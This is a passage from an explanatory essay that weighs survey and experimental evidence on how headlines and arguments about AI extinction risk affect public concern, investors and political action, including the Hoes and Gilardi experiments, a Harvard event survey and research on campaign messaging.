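They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then answered how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second answered how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions.

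| What people rated after reading about extinction | Scale | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, first experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, third experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| Impact of AI's immediate harms, second experiment | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact of AI's immediate harms, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

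Only the increases in the first two rows were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms, even after reading about extinction.

The increases in the first two rows show that frightening headlines can make AI seem more powerful, which is relevant to the marketing charge. But a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is a small change, and the participants were members of the public answering a survey. An investor deciding whether to buy shares has much more information and would probably react differently.

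Longer exposure to the argument may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

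People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most, with 60 percent raising their estimates and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence of how the general public would respond. They also don't show whether anyone later campaigned against AI, invested in it or applied for a job building it.

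Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to sustained political action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and see extinction as unconnected to their own lives. Drawing partly on message tests with 1,063 people, they argue that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

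If talk of extinction impresses investors but doesn't sway voters, companies get the larger prize of the contest model without the stricter rules that could offset it. Campaigners who talk about jobs instead might put more pressure on governments and give rival developers less reason to think that the winner will control the world.

The reaction to Coxon may be an exception. By the time Axios described the panic, his post had over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was about to hold a briefing for other senators. But Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. It would therefore be hard to credit any new law to fear of extinction alone.
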